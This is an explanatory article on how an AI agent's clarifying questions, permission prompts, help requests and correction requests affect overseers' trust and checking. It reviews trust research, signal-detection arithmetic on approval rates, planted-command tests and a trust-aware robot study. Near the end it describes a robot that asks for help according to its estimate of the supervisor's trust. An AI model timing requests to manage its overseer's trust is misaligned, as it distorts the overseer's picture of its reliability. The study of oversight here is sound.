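# How an AI system's requests for feedback affect its overseers' trust and vigilance

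## What do AI systems ask their overseers, and how are trust and vigilance measured?

AI systems that act for someone often stop to ask that person for feedback. A coding agent may ask permission to run a command, a robot may ask for help with a part it cannot grip, and an image classifier may ask its user to mark the pictures it got wrong. The person who answers is the overseer, meaning whoever supervises the system and can approve, correct or stop it. In everyday products, this is the user. Besides helping to steer the system, a request for feedback can also change how much the overseer trusts it and how carefully they check its work afterwards.

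Researchers in aviation, process control and robotics worked on versions of this problem for decades before language models existed. The EU's AI Act has since made it more pressing, because Article 14 requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides this oversight into monitoring the system and intervening when necessary. A request for feedback affects both, because it directs the overseer's attention to a specific point and gives them an opportunity to intervene.

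### Four kinds of request

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a web shop's customer records to a new database. Before changing anything, the agent asks which of two database products to use. This is a clarifying question, which concerns only what the developer wants. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code asks one to four such questions at a time, each with two to four options, and an application can add a box for free text. The developer can hardly give a wrong answer, unless they choose from a list that leaves out the best option.

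An hour later, the agent is about to delete a folder of old backups to free disk space, and the session halts until the developer responds. This is an approval request, which coding tools call a permission prompt. To answer it well, the developer has to work out what the command would do, whether it fits the task, and what the shop would lose if it went wrong. Besides a plain yes or no, an application can let the developer edit the command before it runs, approve all matching commands in future, or refuse and propose an alternative.

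Then the agent reaches the payment provider's login page, which requires a code from the developer's phone, so the agent asks the developer to take over that step. A help request like this requires work from the developer more than judgement. It also reveals a limit of the system, which the other requests may not.

Finally, the agent lists 300 customer records that it has matched between the old database and the new one, and asks the developer to mark any wrong pairs. Answering this correction request properly takes more work than anything else in the session. Nobody knows how many errors the list contains or where they are, and a developer who returns it unmarked may have read all of it or none of it.

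In real sessions, a single request can be of more than one kind. For example, Claude Code can present a whole plan before it edits a file. The developer may accept the plan or send it back with changes, so it is both an approval request and an invitation to correct.

### Where asking sits on the scale of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of how humans and computers can share a task, and engineers still use it. PetroWiki, the online encyclopedia of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, reproduces a revised version. At level 1 the human does everything except the machine's physical operation. At level 3 the computer suggests options, and at level 4 it also proposes one of them. At level 5 it chooses an action and "performs it if human approves". At level 6 the human can only veto the action, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts alone.

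An approval request is level 5 by definition. A clarifying question with a menu of answers is level 3, or level 4 if the agent recommends one, and a help request returns a single step of the task to level 1. One session therefore moves up and down the scale many times, so it makes little sense to call the agent as a whole a level-5 system. Correction requests fit the scale badly because it ranks who decides before an action, and a correction request comes after the output already exists.

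If the overseer pays no attention, a level 5 system stops and waits for approval, while a level 6 system goes ahead. Asking first is therefore a safeguard in principle, but it fails when the overseer presses "yes" without reading.

### Trust, and what people do with it

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Trust therefore applies only when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. Because trust is an attitude, it is distinct from reliance, which is something the overseer does.

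A rival definition, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention. *Trust Us*, a paper on these two much-cited definitions, connects them in a model where the overseer weighs the attitude against the perceived risk and forms an intention to trust or not. The overseer may still not act on that intention. Lee and See mention operators who trust a piece of automation and intend to use it, but have no time to engage it. Workload and confidence in doing the job by hand can also stop people from acting on their intention.

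Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. In a case of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills distrusted automated controllers and rejected them, losing much of their benefit. Whether more trust is good or bad therefore depends on how reliable the system is.

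An overseer's trust can also match a system's average reliability without matching its reliability on particular tasks. A developer might trust a coding agent about the right amount overall, but trust it as much to delete backups, where it sometimes fails, as to rename variables, where it hardly ever does. This developer's trust lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity. Requests could plausibly help, since an agent that asks for help with one kind of step gives its overseer a reason to trust it less on that kind of step alone.

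Lee and See sort the information that feeds trust into performance (how well the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A request can provide any of these kinds of information. The login request reveals a gap in performance, a sharp clarifying question is evidence about process, and a pause before the deletion may look like evidence of good purpose, whether or not it is. This is one reason to expect some requests to raise trust and others to lower it.

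*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) describes two behaviours distinguished in research on alarms: compliance, which is following a system's recommendations or responding to its alarms, and reliance, which is leaving the system alone when it raises none. Applied to an agent's requests, compliance would be what the overseer does when the agent asks, and reliance would be leaving the agent alone while it is silent. The comparison is imperfect, because someone who heeds a fire alarm leaves the building, whereas someone who heeds an approval request stops and examines the command. Clicking "yes" at once answers the request but skips that examination, so it is more like switching the alarm off than heeding it.

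Complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual error rate warrants. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments and found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. A developer who writes code in one window while an agent works in another fits this description well. In automation bias, which is closely related, people rely on the system's output instead of looking for evidence themselves. They then miss problems the system did not flag, or follow its advice when it is wrong.

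### How researchers measure trust

Researchers cannot observe trust directly, so they ask about it or infer it. Kohn and colleagues found thirty measures in use, including sixteen kinds of self-report and nine kinds of behaviour. The most popular published questionnaire has twelve items on qualities such as reliability, integrity and deceptiveness, and later analyses found that it is biased towards positive answers. Home-made scales are even more common, and often consist of a single question about how much the participant trusts the system. A single question is easy to repeat during a task, so researchers can track how trust changes as the system succeeds and fails. But nobody has validated most of these scales, so comparisons of results across experiments are unreliable.

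Some experiments ask participants to estimate how accurate the system is. These estimates measure only beliefs about ability, which Kohn and colleagues warn against treating as the whole of trust. But the experimenter can compare them with the system's true accuracy. If participants estimate that a classifier is right 90% of the time and it is right 70% of the time, their estimate is 20 percentage points too high. To judge whether a rating on a seven-point trust scale is too high, the experimenter would first have to decide what a "5" should mean.

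Behavioural measures include how often people intervene, how often they verify the system's output, and how long they take to decide. These take little extra effort to collect, since the software logs them anyway, but they are hard to interpret. A busy operator may leave the automation alone because they have no attention to spare, which looks the same as trust in the log. Kohn and colleagues also cite evidence that people verify more when they have too little to do.

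Studies in this literature conventionally treat verification as a sign of distrust and a quick decision as a sign of trust. This definition excludes overseers who trust a system and check it anyway, which is a problem for studying oversight. To find out whether trust and checking can vary independently, researchers need to measure trust through what people report or estimate, and measure checking separately.

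### How researchers measure vigilance

Vigilance is how carefully the overseer looks for errors, and the fairest test of it is which errors they catch. Gaube and colleagues give three preconditions for successful monitoring: the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. Monitoring of the backup deletion could fail at any of these. The prompt might show the command without listing the folder's contents, or the developer might skim past the folder's name, or read it and wrongly assume that another copy exists.

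Eye tracking and response times mostly provide evidence about the middle condition. Eye tracking can show that someone looked at the folder name for half a second, but not that they understood what would be deleted. Response time is an even cruder measure, since someone who spends forty seconds on a prompt might be reading carefully, confused or away from the screen. Very short times are more informative, because nobody can evaluate a long command in a fraction of a second.

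The catch rate is the share of truly bad actions or outputs that the overseer stops or corrects, and it covers all three conditions together. Calculating it requires knowing which actions were bad. Nobody has a full record of this in ordinary work, so experimenters plant errors. The test behind Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) is a good example. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through each session, swapped one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what, and approving the command did no damage because only the text of the prompt had changed. Planting one command per person gives a catch rate for the group, but it can't distinguish a careful tester from a lucky one. Planting many more would make dangerous commands more common than they are in real work,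 which might itself make people more vigilant.

Trust and catching errors may not be opposite ends of one scale. Lee and See describe a 1993 study in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman gave people a questionnaire on their general tendency towards complacency about automation, then had them monitor an automated system of constant reliability. The high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and the low scorers 18.7%. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further study, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular system they are using. The result should be treated with caution, because the questionnaire measures a disposition towards machines in general, not trust in that particular system. Still, an experimenter who had used the questionnaire as a stand-in for poor vigilance would have ranked the two groups the wrong way round.

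Data from deployed agents raise the same difficulty. According to Anthropic findings summarised by the investment-industry body CFA UK, new Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Their approvals suggest that they trust the agent more and watch it less, but their interruptions suggest the opposite. Anthropic's interpretation, as The Decoder reported it, is that people switch from checking each step to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. That seems plausible, but neither figure measures what share of the agent's errors users catch, so the switch could have made oversight better or worse.

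### Signal detection and the approval rate

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen, offers a way to keep these things apart. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. For an approval request, there are four possible outcomes:

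| | Overseer objects | Overseer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Request is dangerous | Hit | Miss |
| Request is safe | False alarm | Correct approval |

The hit rate is the share of dangerous requests that draw an objection, so it is the same thing as the catch rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe requests that draw one. From this pair of numbers the theory derives two properties of the reviewer. Sensitivity is the ability to tell dangerous requests from safe ones. Readiness to object (the textbooks call it the criterion, or response bias) is how much suspicion it takes before the reviewer says no. The standard formula for sensitivity is

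d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A reviewer who stops 80% of dangerous requests and 5% of safe ones has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5. Another, who stops 95% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the safe ones, has 1.64 + 0.84, which is the same. This second reviewer catches more and sees no better; they just say no more readily. The distinction matters for the design of requests, because a red warning label could raise the catch rate simply by making people refuse more of everything.

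Now suppose that 1 request in 100 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer approves 99% of requests. A careless one, who approves everything, approves 100%. The gap between flawless oversight and none at all is a single percentage point, and imperfect reviewers scramble the order further:

| Reviewer | Dangerous requests stopped | Safe requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 100% |
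| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 99% |
| Refuses 3 in 100 at random | 3% | 3% | 97% |
| Discerning, slow to object | 80% | 5% | 94% |
| Equally discerning, quick to object | 95% | 20% | 79% |

A high approval rate on its own is almost no evidence of how carefully people review prompts. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, by Anthropic's count. If 1 prompt in 100 were dangerous, that figure would be compatible with any catch rate from zero to 100%. A perfect reviewer would approve 99 of the 100, while a reviewer who refused three at random would approve 97 and usually miss the dangerous one. The approval rate would be more informative if dangerous prompts were common. If 10 in 100 were dangerous, three refusals could stop at most three of them.

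The same arithmetic bears on how ready to object a reviewer ought to be. To keep expected losses lowest, the reviewer should refuse only when the evidence favours danger over safety by a factor of at least

(safe requests ÷ dangerous requests) × (cost of a needless refusal ÷ cost of a miss).

If 1 in 100 commands is dangerous, the first ratio is 99. If losing the backups would be 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless command, the factor is 1, and the reviewer should refuse whenever what they see is more likely from a dangerous command than from a harmless one. If a miss is only ten times as bad, the factor is 9.9, and the reviewer should approve despite mild doubts. Some quick approval is therefore rational, so researchers can demonstrate complacency only by showing that people check less than the risk and stakes justify.

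### How often, when and in what form

Designers decide how often a system asks, at what point in the task, and what the request looks like. The permission modes Anthropic documents for Claude Code vary all three. In Manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, which can mean dozens of approval requests in an afternoon. In auto mode, now the usual starting point, a second model reviews actions in the developer's place, and the agent is also encouraged to keep working without asking clarifying questions. Frequency also depends partly on the overseer's earlier answers, since approving a command and having the system remember it removes all later matching prompts.

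The timing of requests varies separately. In plan mode, the agent asks its main question before the first edit, when changing course takes little work but the developer has only a description to judge. In manual mode, the agent asks just before each action. In another setting, the agent edits files freely and the developer reviews the changes afterwards, with real output to inspect and possibly a lot to undo.

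The form of a request includes its wording, its level of detail, the answers it offers and what happens by default. Anthropic's sample code for a simple approval prompt treats any reply other than "y" as a refusal, so a stray keystroke blocks the action. At the prompt that follows a plan, pressing Shift+Tab approves the plan, although elsewhere the same keys switch between modes.

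## Does being asked to correct a system raise or lower trust in it?

Suppose the developer in the earlier example checks all 300 pairs of customer records and fixes 60 bad matches. Their trust in the agent's matching will probably fall, and it should, because they now know that a fifth of the matches were wrong. But they could have learned that just by reading the list. Several groups of researchers have tested whether giving corrections changes trust by itself. In one experiment, people who repaired a system's obvious mistakes trusted it less than people who only pointed them out. In others, people thought better of a system once they had some say in what it did.

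### Repairing obvious mistakes

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed online workers 90 photographs in three rounds of 30. The workers believed an AI system had drawn boxes around the human faces, but the researchers had placed the boxes by hand and had deliberately boxed something else or left a face out in some photographs. Every worker saw 18 photographs with errors, but the timing varied. The system's accuracy rose from 70% in the first round to 90% in the last for some workers, stayed at 80% for others, and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest.

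About half of the 153 participants had to repair each mistake by deleting a wrong box or drawing a missing one. They read that the system would learn from their repairs, and waited 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly did. The others only marked each image as right or wrong, and believed their answers would go to the researchers at the end. After each round, everyone estimated how accurate the system had been. At the end, they rated how reliable it was, whether its output matched that of a highly competent person, and how easy it was to follow. The researchers combined these ratings into a trust score.

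People who made repairs trusted the system less (F(1,147) = 7.61) and thought it less accurate (F(1,147) = 6.99). If repairing had no effect, differences this large would appear in fewer than one in a hundred experiments. The gap in trust was moderate, at about 0.45 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who made repairs would trust the system less about 62% of the time.

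Honeycutt and colleagues expected the effect to depend on whether the system improved after people corrected it. If it did, people would feel invested in it and trust it more, and if it didn't, they would trust it less. Instead, people who corrected the system trusted it less than those who didn't, whether its accuracy rose, held steady or fell. However, with about 25 people in each group, the study could have missed all but a large difference between these cases.

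Participants in the comparison group also answered a question about every image, so the experiment measures the combined effect of the repair work and the story about learning, not the effect of being asked. No group just watched the system work, so a system that asks its user to flag errors with one click might still raise or lower trust compared with one that never asks.

The experiment is also a poor measure of vigilance. Participants had to judge every image, the mistakes were easy to see, and the researchers excluded anyone who misjudged more than a quarter of either the wrong images or the correct ones. Only 4 of the original 157 participants failed that check. The trust scores don't measure whether people who have made many repairs later look harder for errors when they no longer have to check.

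### Repairing, or believing that the system learns?

The people who made repairs in 2020 also believed that the system was learning from them, so either the repairs or the belief could have lowered their trust. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, separated the two in the first of three new experiments. Participants either repaired the boxes or only judged them, and some in each group read that the system was learning. The system's accuracy stayed at 80% for all 107 participants. The researchers reused their 2020 data for two of the four combinations.

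The story about learning had no detectable effect on trust or estimated accuracy (F(1,103) = 0.17 for the estimates). It may not have been very convincing. People who had read it gave an average rating of 4.71 on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral, when asked whether the system used their feedback correctly.

The effect of making repairs is less clear. Honeycutt and colleagues write in their abstract that it lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but their detailed results for this experiment support a weaker claim. Trust scores did not differ significantly. The difference in estimated accuracy narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (F(1,103) = 3.71); the paper prints a p-value of 0.050, but that F corresponds to about 0.057. The only significant difference was that people who made repairs thought the system had deteriorated more over the session, and it was barely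 significant (F(1,103) = 3.95).

In 2020, by contrast, repairing affected trust and estimated accuracy but had no significant effect on the rating of change. Because the effect appeared on different measures in two such similar experiments, it is less certain than the papers' titles suggest. But the second experiment was too small to refute the first. With 107 people, it had only about a 60% chance of detecting a trust gap as large as the one in 2020. Two of its four groups also came from the earlier data, so even a significant result would not have independently confirmed the first.

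### Corrections that are partly a matter of opinion

The other two experiments in the 2026 paper used text, with 144 online workers in one and 94 computing students in the other. A classifier sorted textbook passages into history or computer science, got 80% of them right, and displayed the five words that influenced it most. One group reviewed its output for quality control, another corrected its answers, and a third both corrected its answers and rewrote the list of five words. Both groups that gave corrections believed the classifier would learn from them.

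Neither experiment found a significant difference between the groups in trust or estimated accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues think this is because the best five words are partly a matter of opinion, whereas a face is either in the box or not. On this view, people who edit a word list feel they are teaching the classifier to work the way they do, while people who redraw a box feel they are fixing its mistakes. They acknowledge that they never varied subjectivity on its own. The texts also differed from the photographs in other ways, and the word lists, unlike the boxes, gave participants some insight into the classifier's reasoning.

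A simpler possibility is that the effect vanished because the extra work no longer fell only on mistakes, as it had with the photographs, and that opinion had nothing to do with it. When there are only two topics, marking an answer as wrong already supplies the right one, so correcting it takes hardly any extra work. Rewriting word lists took more, but people could do it for every passage, including those the classifier had sorted correctly. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by having people also tighten slightly loose boxes on correct images. The task would stay objective and the work would be spread evenly, so if opinion is what matters, repairing should still lower trust.

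### Experiments in which input raised trust

Among people, a chance to give input often has the opposite effect, which psychologists call the voice effect. *Building Commitment, Attachment, and Trust in Strategic Decision-Making Teams* (Korsgaard, Schweiger and Sapienza, 1995) found that members of management teams trusted their leader more when the leader considered their input. Van den Bos, Vermunt and Wilke (1996) reported that people thought a procedure was fairer when they had a say in it. Honeycutt and colleagues point out that both studies also found that asking for input and then ignoring it did harm.

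The voice effect has limits even among people. Van Prooijen, Van den Bos and Wilke (2007), in *Procedural justice in authority relations*, found in two experiments that a chance to speak made less difference to people whose outcomes depended heavily on the authority. They suggest that such people assume the authority may not consider their views. In all this work, the person who gives input has less power than the person who receives it. An overseer has more power than the AI system asking for feedback, which is a reason not to expect the voice effect to carry over unchanged.

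Research on forecasting is closer to the case of a person overseeing a machine. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), by the same researchers, tested whether people would be more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. Participants could earn a bonus for predicting how well high-school students had done on a maths test, and chose between using a statistical model's forecasts and their own. They knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but 76% did when they could shift each forecast by up to ten points. In a second experiment, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't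 change its forecasts, 71% when they could adjust them by up to ten points, and 68% when they could adjust them by up to two.

These percentages measure reliance, which can change without a change in trust. In both experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues found no notable differences in people's confidence in the model. In a third experiment, people who had spent a round adjusting the model's forecasts had more confidence in the model, relative to themselves, than people who had to use its forecasts unchanged. They were also more willing to let the model make the next round of forecasts alone (30% against 12%). However, the people who couldn't adjust the model's forecasts had made none of their own in the first round, so they had not seen how far off they would have been.

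*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiments most like those with the face detector. Participants were asked to imagine that they had to sort their boss's email, and saw 20 messages that a classifier had labelled as being about hockey or baseball. Some gave the classifier no feedback, some confirmed or corrected each label, and others supplied three words per message that it should look for. Half of the participants also saw an explanation, which listed the three words that had most influenced each label. Even those who gave the classifier no feedback worked out the right label for every message, but they told only the researchers.

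Giving either kind of feedback raised people's trust in a weak classifier, which got 15 of the 20 messages right (F(2,172) = 4.27, 178 participants). But people who supplied words rated it as less accurate than people who gave no feedback did (F(2,172) = 4.72). Feedback had no overall effect on trust in a strong classifier, which got 18 of 20 right (180 participants). However, people who had to supply words without seeing any explanation trusted it less than people who neither gave feedback nor saw an explanation.

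### Why would correcting change trust?

Honeycutt and colleagues favour an explanation based on memory. In the face task, people could confirm a correct image at once but had to click and drag to fix a wrong one. The mistakes therefore took up more of the session, and people may have remembered them more easily when rating the system. This explanation fits the 2020 results and the finding that the story about learning made no difference. It also fits the text experiments, if the effect disappeared there because people worked on both right and wrong answers.

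The memory explanation fits the email experiments less well. Participants who supplied words for every message did the same work for correct and incorrect labels, yet they still perceived the weak classifier as less accurate. Neither paper on face detection measured what people remembered. A follow-up study could easily show participants the photographs again a few minutes later and ask which ones had contained mistakes. If memory is the cause, people who made repairs should recognise more of the errors, and the gap in trust between them and people who made none should shrink among participants who remember the same number.

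Irritation at the extra work is another possible explanation. But the most laborious kind of feedback in the email experiments, three words for each of 20 messages, raised trust in the weak classifier, and rewriting word lists had no significant effect in the text experiments. If effort matters, it may matter mainly when it seems pointless. People have little reason to supply 60 words to a classifier that is right on 18 of 20 messages, and Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that users may not want to give detailed feedback unless they understand why the model needs it. Participants may also have taken the demand for words as a sign that the classifier was weak, as they might with a robot that asks for help.

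A sense of control seems to explain the forecasting results, in which being allowed two points of adjustment worked almost as well as being allowed ten. But it had no such effect on the people who repaired face boxes, even though they could change the boxes however they liked. Two differences between the tasks may explain why. The forecasters' adjustments affected their own bonus, while nobody in the face task had any use for the corrected photographs. The forecasters also didn't know the students' real results while they were adjusting, so no single forecast was visibly wrong and they could believe that every change was an improvement. None of these experiments covers a case like that of a developer fixing a bad match between two customer records, who has control and a stake in the outcome but also sees the mistake clearly.

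The face experiments are a weak test of whether feeling ignored by a system lowers people's trust in it. The system never used anyone's repairs, and its accuracy stayed at 80%, so its output gave participants no reason to think it had used them. Reading that the system was learning still didn't lower their trust. But most participants seem not to have felt ignored, since they gave mildly positive ratings of how it used their feedback. Honeycutt and colleagues also cite earlier work by Stumpf and colleagues, in which users whose feedback seemed to change nothing became more frustrated than if they had never had a chance to give any.

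The face and email experiments may conflict because their participants expected different things to happen next. Smith-Renner and colleagues told participants that the classifier would incorporate their feedback after the 20 messages, then asked whether they would trust it to sort their boss's email. Among people working with the weak classifier, 76% of those who had supplied words expected it to improve, compared with 59% of those who had corrected labels and 47% of those who had given no feedback. A person can think a classifier has done badly so far and still trust the version they have just helped to fix, which would explain how supplying words could raise trust while lowering perceived accuracy. The people who corrected face boxes rated the system after the last round, when no further update was due, and the questions were about its current performance.

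If that is right, correcting a system lowers people's opinion of its past work and raises their hopes for its future work, and the trust score depends on which of these the question measures. Some of the trust in the email experiments would then have rested on expected improvement, since participants never saw how the classifier performed after an update. If it had kept making the same mistakes, their trust might well have dropped below where it started.

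### Was the lower trust better calibrated?

Lower trust would be an improvement if people had trusted the system too much to begin with. In the 2020 experiment, the system's true accuracy averaged 80% for all participants, and Honeycutt and colleagues wrote in 2026 that those who corrected the system had underestimated it. Their lower trust therefore doesn't seem to have corrected overtrust. However, the significance test compared the two groups with each other, not with the true accuracy, so it doesn't show which group's estimate was closer to 80%. If one group had estimated 75% and the other 88%, the lower estimate would have been more accurate.

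The evidence on perceived change is clearer. In the 2026 face experiment, the system's accuracy was the same in every round, but participants' estimates of it fell between the first round and the third in all groups. Looking back at the end, participants who had made repairs reported a larger decline than the others did, so they were further from the truth.

Correcting the system does not seem to have stopped people from noticing real changes in its accuracy. Participants in the 2020 study easily told rising accuracy from constant or falling accuracy, and those who made corrections rated the changes much as everyone else did. Those who made corrections may have held the system to a harsher standard throughout.

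In the text experiments, people's estimates of the classifier's accuracy rose while its actual accuracy stayed at 80%, whether or not they gave corrections. Honeycutt and colleagues see this as a risk of over-reliance. But a rising estimate isn't necessarily an overestimate. Someone who guesses 65% after the first round and 78% after the last has become better calibrated, even if they wrongly believe that the classifier improved. The rise does show that people's impressions can change considerably without any change in the system. A developer who has just fixed 60 of an agent's 300 matches would do better to judge its accuracy from that count, which gives 80%, than from how the session felt.

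In the email experiments, the extra trust in the weak classifier had some basis. When Smith-Renner and colleagues applied each participant's feedback after the study, label corrections raised that classifier's average accuracy from 76.5% to 83.6%, and word feedback raised it to 86.2%. Word feedback raised the strong classifier's accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points. People expected both classifiers to improve, and many expected improvement even when they had given no feedback. Of the 60 people who had given the weak classifier no feedback, 53% predicted that it would correctly label a message it had previously got wrong.

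Relying more on the model clearly helped people in the forecasting experiments, because it forecast better than they did. In the second round of the third experiment, those who chose their own forecasts were off by 24.5 percentile points on average, against 18.2 for those who used the model alone. But people learn nothing about how good a model is from being allowed to shift its forecasts by two points. Being allowed to do so made them more willing to use a good model, and would presumably have made them more willing to use a somewhat worse one too, though Dietvorst and colleagues suspect that people would still reject a very bad one.

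## Does a robot that asks for help gain or lose its supervisor's trust?

A correction follows a mistake, but a robot that asks for help has not failed yet and might not have failed at all, so its supervisor has to work out what the request implies. The robot may be incompetent and deserve less trust, or it may know its limits, in which case the supervisor can trust it more with whatever it does attempt.

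The difficulty of the step should help a supervisor decide how a request for help affects their trust in the robot. Suppose a robot asks for help with a tin at the front of an otherwise empty shelf. A capable robot that judged its own abilities well would have no reason to ask, so the request suggests that this one is weak or misjudges its abilities. If the tin stands behind a row of bottles, a robot with good judgement might ask, but so would a weak one. The request rules out only a reckless robot that grabs at everything. To tell a prudent robot from a weak one, the supervisor has to see whether it asks for help on hard steps but manages easy ones alone.

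### The shelf-picking experiment

*Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) studied this with a simulated robot that takes objects off grocery shelves and drops them into a bin. On each trial, the robot either tried to collect an object or asked its supervisor to collect it by steering the arm with a joystick. When the robot was about to try, the supervisor could let it proceed or collect the object themselves instead. Trials were hard if an obstacle blocked the arm's direct path and easy otherwise. Without intervention, the robot succeeded on 97% of easy trials and 75% of hard ones, with failures occurring at random.

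The supervisors were told to earn as many points as possible for the team. A successful attempt by the robot earned 3 points and a failed one lost 4. The team earned 1 point if the robot asked for help and none if the supervisor stepped in without being asked.

The researchers recruited 39 students and excluded six for behaviour such as not paying attention or constantly checking their phones. The other 33 completed 71 trials each, 41 easy and 30 hard. The robot asked for help at random, on about 10% of easy trials and 33% of hard ones, so a request did not indicate whether it would have failed on that particular object. But participants had been told beforehand that the robot could usually recognise a difficult shelf and adjust to it, and that it might occasionally ask for assistance. This favours a charitable interpretation of a request, as a sign that the robot had recognised a difficulty.

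Mangalindan and colleagues then fitted a model in which a supervisor's trust is in one of two hidden states, high or low. They used an algorithm to infer the state from when supervisors stepped in, and to estimate how likely each kind of event was to switch it. By these estimates, 82% of supervisors began with high trust. On hard trials, supervisors left the robot alone 94% of the time when their trust was high and 43% of the time when it was low. On easy trials, they almost always left it alone, whatever their trust.

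| What happened on the trial | Chance that high trust fell | Chance that low trust rose |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: robot succeeded | 0 | 0 |
| Easy: robot failed, or supervisor stepped in | 0.71 | 0 |
| Easy: robot asked for help | 0 | 0 |
| Hard: robot succeeded | 0 | 0.64 |
| Hard: robot failed, or supervisor stepped in | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Hard: robot asked for help | 0 | 0.13 |

The paper's most interesting result is in the last row. When a distrustful supervisor got a help request on a hard trial, the estimated probability that their trust became high was 0.13. Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that such a supervisor expects the robot to fail and takes the request as a sign of caution. This may be right, but the standard error is 0.17, so the data are about as consistent with no effect as with an effect twice as large. There was little data on this case, because the robot made only about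 ten requests per person on hard trials and most people's trust was high for most of the session.

The estimates are more precise for supervisors who already trusted the robot. Their trust stayed high after a request on a hard trial (standard error 0.06) and after requests on easy trials (standard error 0.11). The easy-trial result is surprising, because asking for help should look most like incompetence when the task is easy. The briefing may have made those requests look less like incompetence. Each person also received only about four of them, which may have been too few to annoy anyone.

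The model also implies that a distrustful supervisor was more likely to regain trust when the robot attempted a hard trial than when it asked for help. If the supervisor left the robot alone on a hard trial, trust recovered with probability 0.75 × 0.64 + 0.25 × 0.12, or about 0.51. Even allowing for the 57% of attempts that such a supervisor would cut short, the probability is about 0.29, more than twice the figure for asking. These estimates are also rough (the standard error on the 0.64 is 0.27). Asking never put high trust at risk, whereas a failure on a hard trial destroyed it a third of the time.

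The hidden state may not really be trust, since the algorithm infers it from people leaving the robot alone, which is reliance. To check, the researchers had participants rate their trust from 0 to 10 each time the robot cleared a shelf. The inferred probability of high trust did rise with these ratings. But nobody gave a rating below 3, and even a neutral rating of 5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.81 on the fitted curve. People in the model's low-trust state were therefore fairly rare in this experiment, which is one reason the model's estimates for them are so uncertain.

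### When is it worth asking?

The researchers used the fitted model to decide when the robot should ask. Most of their answer follows from simple arithmetic. If the supervisor leaves the robot alone on a hard trial, the attempt is worth on average

0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points.

An attempt that the supervisor cuts short is worth nothing, so the value of trying depends on their trust:

- high trust: 0.94 × 1.25 ≈ 1.18 points
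- low trust: 0.43 × 1.25 ≈ 0.54 points

Asking is always worth 1 point. The robot should therefore try when trust is high and ask when it is low. It can't observe trust, though, and has to act on a probability b that trust is high. The two options are equally good when

1.18b + 0.54(1 − b) = 1,

which gives b ≈ 0.73 before rounding the inputs. On a hard trial, the robot should ask whenever b is below that. On an easy trial, trying is worth at least 2.7 points at either level of trust, so it should never ask.

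Mangalindan and colleagues got the same threshold, about 0.73, from a planning algorithm that also counted the effect of each action on later trials. They describe the policy as building trust when trust is low. But the arithmetic above covers only one trial and leaves out any benefit from building trust, so that benefit can have had little influence on the threshold. The robot asks mainly because a distrustful supervisor would probably have taken over anyway. Either way, the supervisor collects the object with the joystick, but the team gets a point only if the robot asked first.

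The policy therefore depends heavily on how many points the designers assigned to a request. By the same one-trial arithmetic, the robot would never ask if asking earned 0.5 points, and would ask on every hard trial if it earned 1.2. The threshold is also uncertain because the model's estimates are uncertain. Moving the 43% figure up or down by its standard error of 15 points shifts the threshold to about 0.61 or 0.79.

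On hard trials, the robot decides whether to ask for help based on its estimate of the supervisor's trust. Its chance of success on these trials is 75% whoever is watching, so a supervisor would be mistaken to take its requests as a sign that it knew its limits. This is a small, openly documented case of a system that asks for help in order to manage trust.

### Testing the policy

In a second experiment, 18 new participants each worked with two versions of the robot, in random order, for 40 trials per version. One version followed the policy above. The other ignored trust and used the average rate at which people had stepped in on hard trials, 18.5%. At that rate, an attempt was worth 1.02 points and asking for help was worth 1, so this version never asked. If people had stepped in just over 20% of the time, it would have asked on every hard trial.

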